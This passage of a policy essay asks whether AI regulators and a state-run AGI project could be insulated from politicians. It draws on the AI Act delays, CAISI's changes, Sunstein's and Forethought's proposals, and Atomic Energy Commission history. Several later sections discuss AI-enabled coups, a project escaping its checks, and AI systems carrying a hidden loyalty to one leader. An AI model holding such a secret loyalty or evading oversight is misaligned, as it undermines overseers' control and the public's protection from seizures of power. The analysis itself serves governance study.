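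The European Union also postponed its AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This may well be true, and if so, even a legislature with no temptation to delay the rules would have had a reason to wait. Elections had also changed the membership of the European Parliament since it passed the Act.

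Both cases fit the time-inconsistency explanation but don't prove it. The European case also shows a limit to what an insulated agency can do. The legislature changed the law itself, so even the best-protected enforcement body would have had to accept the new dates.

### What successors reversed and what they kept

The political uncertainty explanation has a clearer example. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models, among other things, to report safety test results to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records.

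Biden's opponents had said what they would do, and they needed nobody else's consent because the policy rested on an executive order. Biden himself had not broken a promise. It is less clear which explanation fits other changes to AI bodies in Britain and the United States.

| Change | Who created the policy or body | Who changed it | How far it was a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI revoked, January 2025 | Democrats | Republicans | Complete |
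| UK AI Safety Institute renamed, February 2025 | Conservatives | Labour | Slight |
| US AI Safety Institute renamed, June 2025 | Democrats | Republicans | Partial |
| US consortium on AI safety renamed, May 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Partial |
| US export controls lifted, summer 2026 | Trump administration | Trump administration | Complete, within weeks |
| US testing body renamed again and moved towards the White House, autumn 2026 | Trump administration | Trump administration | Change of control |

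The British institute began in November 2023 under a Conservative government. Labour won power in July 2024 and renamed it the AI Security Institute seven months later. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected its work on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. But a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025) stressed that risks might come "from the models themselves". Labour thus kept the part of the remit that matters most for restraining AI.

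The American institute changed more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, called it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission continuing under a new name, with bipartisan support.

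Later events partly support this. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, according to CAISI's announcement, and a taskforce it inherited from the Biden years had grown to include more than ten agencies. The government also used its powers over AI companies more actively in 2026 than in 2025. A Democrat who predicted in 2024 that a Republican government would stop testing models and never restrict one would have been wrong.

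So only the revocation of the order is a clear case of rivals undoing a policy. It shows that replacement risk is real for AI, but not that this risk leads governments to insulate anything. Biden's officials could see the risk and still left the order and the institute without statutory protection. They may have lacked the votes, since Republicans controlled the House from January 2023.

The explanation gives some reason to expect future attempts to insulate a body that restrains AI. In the earlier inequality, a party accepts greater drawbacks from insulation when it expects more harm from its rival. A party that favors restraint may expect great harm because the release of a dangerous system might be impossible to undo. But the other side may fear restraint just as much if it expects a foreign power to win the race. Each party would then have strong reason to insulate its own policy and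 to stop its opponents from insulating theirs.

The November 2026 elections set up a partial test. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), while Trump remains president. The new House majority, at just under 60%, is within the range where Lewis estimated that divided government starts to make insulated agencies more likely. Democrats are well short of the votes needed to override a veto.

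The bills Democrats have supported so far don't look like attempts to keep AI policy away from Trump. The AI Kill Switch Act would give its shutdown power to a department he controls, and its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted to pass it before the new Congress met. He introduced it with a Republican, which fits a shared concern about AI companies better than an attempt to bind a rival. Lieu may also have thought the law wouldn't allow a more independent agency.

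### How insulated the present bodies are

The American centre has almost no insulation. Lutnick could rename it and change its remit by announcement. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and the next one, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a September order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

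In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press calls the centre an independent division of that department, but also says that officials had to report informally to the White House and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

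The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its priorities too. Both institutes test models with the companies' agreement and cannot forbid a release. They are therefore not full restraint bodies, though a government could use their findings to restrain a company by other means. Gilardi would probably score both 0, as he did wherever a ministry did the work itself.

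The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can require a company to restrict or withdraw one. The office has no protection from the Commission's own leaders, but the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French or German minister can't order the office to approve a domestic company's model. Of the three bodies, it is the only one with much protection from the politicians most likely to be tempted to favor a national champion.

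None of these governments has yet created an insulated body to restrain AI, so the best available evidence about motives comes from people who have proposed one.

### The reasons people give for an independent regulator

The proposal closest to a central bank is in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He suggests a commission of perhaps five members that could make rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. Less certainly, he suggests that AI companies might pay for it and that it might license systems. He thinks there is a good argument for independence "to reduce political pressures in this domain". That argument would apply both to a president who is tempted to help a domestic company and to a new president who disagrees with the policy.

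Sunstein doubts that Congress is still allowed to create such a commission, so he suggests that a president could publicly agree to dismiss its members only for cause. No court could enforce this agreement. In the game, approval leaves the state 3 better off than refusal, so the agreement would work only if the embarrassment of breaking it left the state more than 3 worse off. It would not protect against rivals, because the next president would not have made the agreement.

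The Treasury plan used a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the version Eastland and Cook describe, the AI regulator would also report to the SEC, and the industry would help set its standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, which the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised. The reason given was certainty for companies. That is a form of credible commitment, but the commitment is to let companies sell their products.

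The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) wants to keep the government further away. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, he proposes an independent board to write safety standards and auditors to check whether companies follow them. He models this on international accounting, where the board that writes the standards separated in 2001 from the industry that paid for it, and its members gave up their firm affiliations. Since 2009, public regulators have been able to veto its appointments but have had no other power over it.

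Gadinis also argues from credibility, in his case the credibility of the companies. They already publish safety policies and test results, but outsiders can't tell whether a company followed its own procedure. He points out that OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to check its chief executive and collapsed when it tried. The board he proposes would solve part of the measurement problem by giving auditors a written standard. It would still need somebody to punish companies that failed the audit, and a government that can withhold punishment can give in to the temptation to do so.

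In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposes an office modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. It would place examiners inside AI companies, and every year they would test whether a company's staff could take over manually or shut its system down in an emergency the company had not seen in advance. Hughes worries that examiners will come to sympathise with the companies, so he would move the chief examiners every three years. Fourteen-year terms, which would protect examiners from presidents, would not address this danger.

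None of these proposals combines long staggered terms, for-cause protection and its own income, as the Federal Reserve does, and none openly aims to bind the next government. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want a new expert agency, come closest to stating that aim when they cite two legal scholars' view that regulation by presidents is less stable than regulation by statute. However, the reasons people give for their proposals, like those ministers give in speeches, are weak evidence of their motives.

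### What American law still permits

A restraint body with binding powers and for-cause protection is probably no longer lawful in the United States. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss without cause the heads of agencies that make rules, enforce them or decide cases. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protections are now vulnerable. That commission decides whether companies may run nuclear reactors, much as a restraint body would decide whether companies may train or release AI systems.

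The exception for the Federal Reserve is unlikely to help an AI regulator, since no eighteenth-century institution resembles one. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Barrett thought the exception was in "serious tension" with the rule that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out Congress's orders against private parties. Under that rule, a body that refuses to let a company release a model exercises executive power. Congress can't safely give the job to the Fed either, because the exception may cover little beyond monetary policy.

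A private board might still face these limits. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the protection from removal given to members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was private in form but had government powers. A board that only wrote standards would be less likely to face these limits than one that could block a release.

Congress may still be able to protect a body that investigates and reports but cannot forbid anything. In Ludema and Olofsgård's model, such an adviser can be enough if the temptation is mild and the government doesn't know the facts, and officials often depend on specialists to judge an AI model. Publishing the advice would help further. In the game, the state would refuse if a public warning raised the political cost of approval from 2 to more than 5. The adviser would need a legal right to publish, which the American centre evidently lacks.

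Congress can also protect a policy without protecting the officials who apply it. It can fund an agency outside the annual budget, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024. It can put the burden of proof on developers, as it does with new drugs, so that a court could overturn an approval if a lenient agency head ignored the evidence. It could also write the ban itself into law, as some Democrats want for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Such a law would resemble Kydland and Prescott's law against building on the flood plain, and it would need a definition of superintelligence that companies couldn't easily get around.

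State regulators are another possibility, because the president can't dismiss them. California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days. Its officials may be tempted to protect local companies too, but a change of president doesn't replace them. Congress could take this protection away. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. The choice between these versions could matter more for protecting AI restraints from future presidents than any term of office Congress gives a federal regulator.

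## Which explanation fits a state-run AGI project

A restraint body can only stop other people's AI systems. A state-run AGI project would have a system of its own, so the law that insulated it would also settle who could give that system orders. Politicians may find that authority much harder to give up than the power to approve a company's product.

### Whose misuse the proposals fear

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the US government might bring all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and direct the supply of materials they need. The government might be able to use the Act to take up so much of the industry's capacity that nobody else could train an advanced system. If so, a president could start the project without a new law, and no statute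 would insulate it.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. But it would be closer to the government and much more powerful than any one of several projects, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice misuse. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good for these reasons, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

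The same note describes a problem of time inconsistency, without using the term. A government might centralise AGI development to get far enough ahead of China to be able to pause at the most dangerous stage. But if it had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing could be politically harder. China might also race less if it believed the government would pause. A project head who feared accidents more than the president did could make a promise to pause more believable, like Rogoff's central banker. However, a secret project can't easily show a foreign government that it has stopped.

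Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, worry about the people in charge of the system. A coup normally needs willing soldiers and officials. If AI systems did their work and obeyed only one leader, that leader would need hardly any human supporters. Forethought's summary of the report names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. An elected leader could also use AI to gradually dismantle checks and balances while in office, as *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses.

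Others fear the companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that something as dangerous as AI should not be in the hands of oligarchs. His remedy, nationalization, would give politicians more control over AI, so it gives no reason to insulate a project from them.

| Subject | Danger | Who would control the system |
|---|---|---|
| One Western project or several | A small group holds too much power, or the government races when it should pause | The project's leaders and the government |
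| AI-enabled coups | Those in charge seize power | A head of state, project leader or military official |
| An international project | The leading country becomes a dictatorship | That country's government |
| Nationalisation | Owners put their own interests first | Private companies |

The third row refers to the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

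Most of these works focus on the danger from whoever is in charge, including the government that sets up the project. None focuses mainly on the usual fear in the political uncertainty explanation, that one party will build the system and a rival party will inherit it. A government that intends to misuse the system has little reason to bind itself, and one that doesn't may not see the need. The opposition, the legislature, the project's own staff and foreign allies are the most likely to want the project outside the government's control. The closest match among the earlier cases is a Congress that insulates an agency from the sitting president.

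### A promise to allies

Foreign allies have more to bargain with than most of these groups, and Forethought's 2026 plan is designed to use that leverage. It would create an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Several of the other members make chips or the machines needed to produce them, and could refuse to supply the United States if they expected it to use AGI against them.

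The United States would have 52% of the votes and decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a system or what values to train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founding members. The other eight founders would share 15%, so without votes from other members, the United States would need all eight to reach two-thirds (52 + 15 = 67).

The plan would also let other countries and companies buy up to 23% of the equity, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then pass the two-thirds test alone, and the requirement for six founding members would be the only check left.

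The plan has safeguards besides votes. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make a trained AI system work, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Forethought explains that these measures guard against the United States taking over the project once AGI exists.

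This is credible commitment in nearly its original form. The United States would later be tempted to break its promise, and its allies would have to decide whether to cooperate before then. The promise would have to bind every future US government, but mainly because the allies would not believe it otherwise. A president might not accept the plan, but Forethought thinks acceptance is more likely if American leaders come to expect an extremely rapid advance in AI, because other countries would then be more willing to make serious threats to get a share of control.

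### High stakes raise the cost of insulation too

Within one country, the earlier inequality applies. A party gains from insulation when (1 − p)(1 + s) > c, where p is its chance of holding office, s is the harm it expects from its rival, and c is what it gives up through insulation. AGI could make s very large. But a party that insulated an AGI project would also give up a great deal, and might worry about what the project would do once insulated.

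Suppose p = 0.5 and s = 5, so that (1 − p)(1 + s) = 3.

| Cost of insulation (c) | Insulate | Keep control | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2 | Insulate |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | Insulate |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | Keep control |

At c = 2, the party would prefer no project, and it insulates one only if it can't prevent it, for example because the government has already started it. At c = 4, it fears an insulated project so much that it would rather leave the project uninsulated and risk the rival controlling it.

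High stakes alone therefore do not justify insulation. If a more powerful system doubles both c and 1 + s, the best choice stays the same. The choice depends on how much worse it would be for a rival to control the system than for nobody in politics to control it. A party that sees both outcomes as nearly equally bad will keep control unless it is almost certain to lose office.

Insulation that might fail is also less attractive than in the earlier examples. At c = 2, it needs a better than even chance of surviving the feared rival, whereas about one in nine was enough at c = 0.6.

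### When control changes who wins elections

The calculation so far assumes that insulating the project does not affect the party's chance of staying in office. That assumption is reasonable for a wetlands agency, but it may be badly wrong for an AGI system that could write campaign messages for every voter, find damaging facts about opponents or plan how to get around the courts.

With s = 5 and c = 2 as before, and p = 0.5, insulation yields −1 and keeping control yields −2, so the party insulates. But if control of AGI raises p, the party's chance of staying in office, to 0.8, keeping control yields 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, which is better than −1. The party stops insulating once control raises p above two-thirds.

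The party out of office faces the opposite situation. If both parties fear each other equally and have the same c, their payoffs after the next election are:

| Party | Chance of holding office | No insulation | Insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the system | 80% | −0.2 | −1 |
| Does not control the system | 20% | −3.8 | −1 |
| Does not yet know whether it will | 50% | −2.0 | −1 |

Two parties that don't yet know who will control the system should both prefer insulation, much as both parties in Strausz's model prefer an agency before an uncertain election. Once one party controls the system, it has a reason to refuse insulation. The best time to insulate an AGI project would therefore be before its system can influence elections, but politicians may not yet take the danger seriously then.

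A patient incumbent might still agree to insulation later, because a rival who won would gain the same advantage. If whoever holds office has an 80% chance of keeping it at each election, today's incumbent has an 80%, 68%, 61% and 56% chance of being in office after each of the next four elections. Keeping control averages −0.82 over three terms and −1.02 over four, so a party that looked four elections ahead would narrowly prefer insulation. But if the chance of keeping office were 95%, keeping control would be the better choice in each of the next ten terms, or forty years, which is further ahead than most politicians plan. If control let a government stop holding fair elections, that government would have even less reason to give up the system.

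Researchers could study whether control of AI has this effect by comparing the re-election rates of governments that have exclusive access to an advanced system with those of similar governments that don't, before and after the system arrives. A higher rate would not be enough evidence by itself, because AI might also bring economic growth, which voters reward. Researchers would have to check whether the advantage remained after accounting for growth, and whether it disappeared where opposition parties had systems of similar quality.

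There is already some evidence from television that control of persuasive technology can change an election, at least where voters have few other sources of information. During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only one national television channel was independent of the government. In a 2011 article, the economists Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated that access to this channel reduced the vote for the government's party by about 9 percentage points.

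Records of how officials use a system would be more direct evidence. Auditors could check whether anyone had asked it to draft campaign material, monitor journalists or choose which opponents to investigate. If a government refused to show auditors these records, that would be a warning sign, though the government might have real secrets to protect.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States faced a similar question after the Second World War, when it had to decide who would take over the atomic bomb programme from the army. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill drafted in the War Department. It proposed a commission of nine part-time members, who would choose an administrator to run the programme. Serving officers could hold these posts.

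Many scientists from the wartime laboratories opposed the May–Johnson bill because they feared military control and strict secrecy. Truman's budget director objected for a different reason, according to *The New World*, the commission's official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. He thought the president would have too little control over the commission. Truman supported the bill at first but then turned against it.

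In December Senator Brien McMahon, a Democrat, introduced a rival bill. It proposed a commission of five full-time members serving "at the pleasure of the President", so Truman could have dismissed them for any reason. Congress changed this before passing the bill as the Atomic Energy Act, signed on 1 August 1946. Under section 2, commissioners would eventually serve staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them on the same three grounds as members of the Federal Trade Commission.

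The date seems to fit the political uncertainty explanation, since the Democrats lost both chambers of Congress three months later. But the Senate passed the bill by voice vote, and the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg had helped to shape it, so it was hardly an attack on the Republicans. The first commissioners' terms would all end in August 1948, when staggered terms would begin. This could have been a trial period, but it would also have let Truman fill the longer terms shortly before the next presidential election.

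Republicans noticed this second possibility. In 1948 Truman nominated the sitting commissioners for terms of one to five years. The Republicans, who now controlled Congress and expected to win the presidency, instead extended all the existing terms to June 1950 so that a Republican president could choose the next members. Truman won the election and made the choice. The political uncertainty explanation predicts that rivals will behave as the Republicans did. But the Republicans were delaying the insulation, so their behaviour is weak evidence about why Congress had written it into the Act.

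Credible commitment also explains part of the Act. The government needed scientists to stay in its laboratories, and it was trying to persuade other countries to accept international control of atomic energy. Both groups had reason to care whether civilians were in charge. However, scientists had supported McMahon's bill when it still let the president dismiss commissioners at will, which suggests that they wanted protection from the army more than from the president.

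Military control remained the most heated question in 1946. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Vandenberg proposed a military board to review the commission's work. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, warned that this could lead to "military fascism". Under the final Act, a military committee could advise on military applications and object to the commission's decisions. If the secretary of war or the navy agreed with an objection, he could take it to the president, who made the final decision.

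The Act also left the president in control of the weapons. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, and he could order it to deliver them to the armed forces. In 1948 the military asked for custody of the bombs and Truman refused. The next year, three of the five commissioners advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Their protection from dismissal didn't stop Truman from ordering the commission to go ahead in January 1950.

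Congress had therefore insulated the people who ran the programme but not the decisions that mattered most. In the model's terms, c was small for Truman, which may help explain why he signed the Act. A president might accept a similar arrangement for an AGI project, in which the managers are protected but the president decides how to use the system. This would protect the project's technical work from interference but do almost nothing to stop a president who wanted to misuse AGI.

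The bomb also differed from AGI in its effect on elections. A president could not use it to persuade American voters or monitor the opposition, and the Democrats lost both houses of Congress in 1946 despite controlling it. Congress could reasonably treat p as fixed when it passed the Act. The Act's history therefore offers little evidence about whether a government would give up a system that could help it win elections.

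### What the US government has done

The US government does not have a project like the one these proposals describe. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform for scientific AI with national laboratories, universities and companies. Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* quotes the order's call for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. But the mission's main stated aim is faster scientific discovery. The president can also dismiss the energy secretary or revoke the order.

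State ownership has had some support on the right as well as the left. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) criticised Republicans in July for wanting the government to own stakes in AI companies. A stake could give officials influence over a company's AGI work without creating an agency that Congress could insulate.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator,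 and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders creates no public body to insulate. It sets up no common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and companies are to develop the standards among themselves. Any independence is within the companies or between a company and its auditor. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Until then, the accord doesn't bind Trump's successor, and a company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment.

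Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that they answer to the president and his chief of staff. They have 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and their charter includes the question of how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

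The Force has no visible insulation. All four of its leaders hold other posts from which Trump can dismiss them. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, that includes the trade commission's chairman. Trump did not say what powers the Force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to Trump's view. Trump seems to have followed the ally principle and kept his controls, as we would expect of a president who saw no need to bind himself or his successors.

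The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which will work with Clayton's and be led by the attorney general or people he chooses. Under a memorandum of 13 October, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they seek charges in cases that involve AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This could help coordinate cases, but it also gives the department's political leaders more chance to influence them.

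The Justice Department announced its task force on 5 November, two days after Trump's party lost control of Congress. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate AI companies. Replacement risk is therefore clear, but neither party has responded by proposing an insulated project. Even Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to pause advanced AI would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence headed by a secretary, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The president could presumably dismiss the secretary, as in other departments. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

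### Whether an insulated project would answer to anyone

If an AGI project were insulated so that elected politicians could not direct or dismiss its leaders, those leaders might themselves become the unaccountable power that people feared. Forethought already lists them among the likely plotters. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government.

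This objection is much stronger for AGI than for a central bank. The Fed can choose an interest rate that Congress dislikes, but it can't stop Congress from rewriting its statute, whereas an AGI project might be able to. Forethought wrote in a 2024 note that it had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough to stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. For-cause protection could make the problem worse, because a president would need evidence to dismiss a project leader, and an AI system's secret loyalty to that leader might be very hard to detect.

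Others object to any government control. Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that major technological revolutions regularly bring calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety. Insulating the project would not resolve this objection.

The Atomic Energy Commission's record gives the objection some support. In the 1950s the commission assured people living near its Nevada test site that fallout was not dangerous, although its own staff had reasons for concern. It also promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 partly because of this dual role. But secrecy probably did more harm than the commissioners' protection from dismissal. Presidents had ordered the weapons programme, and a joint committee of Congress had a legal right to full information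 about it.

One reply to the objection is that a project can be protected from orders and still be open to scrutiny. A law could stop the president from telling the project whom to spy on, while letting legislators, courts and auditors see what it does. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and more oversight of AI projects. Oversight works only if the overseers understand the system, and the joint committee's experience suggests that they may come to share the project's aims and its secrets.

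A government could also limit what the project does. Forethought suggests that the project might only train and test models, then share slightly less advanced versions with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The project's leaders would then have less of an advantage over everyone else. But Forethought admits that a government can reverse such rules more easily than it can remove real competitors.

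Dividing physical control is harder to reverse. A president who wanted to take over the international project would need encrypted weights held in other countries, and the arrangement would not depend on American courts or Congress to enforce it. But Forethought is unsure whether splitting the weights is technically feasible, and a government that seized the data centres on its own soil might be able to disable the switches.

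The arrangement could also be temporary. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favours explicitly interim rules, so that the first people to control AGI do not settle everything permanently. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent. In 1964 the United States had about 60% of Intelsat's votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. It had also promised to renegotiate, and it accepted a 40% limit under the agreements that took effect in 1973.

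But satellites gave the United States little power over the countries it was negotiating with. Forethought's draft treaty would allow up to five years after AGI arrives to agree on permanent rules. By then, the leading country would have much more to lose by sharing control and might no longer need its allies' chips or talent, so its promise to renegotiate would be hardest to believe when the renegotiation was due.

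The most promising reply may be to ensure that nobody has the only advanced system. Davidson and colleagues want projects to share their systems with several groups, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. If opposition parties, courts and journalists had systems nearly as good as the government's, outsiders would be more likely to notice misuse by the project's leaders, and controlling the project would help an incumbent less in elections. But sharing would also give more people the chance to misuse a dangerous system, and preventing that is one of the main reasons for wanting a single project.
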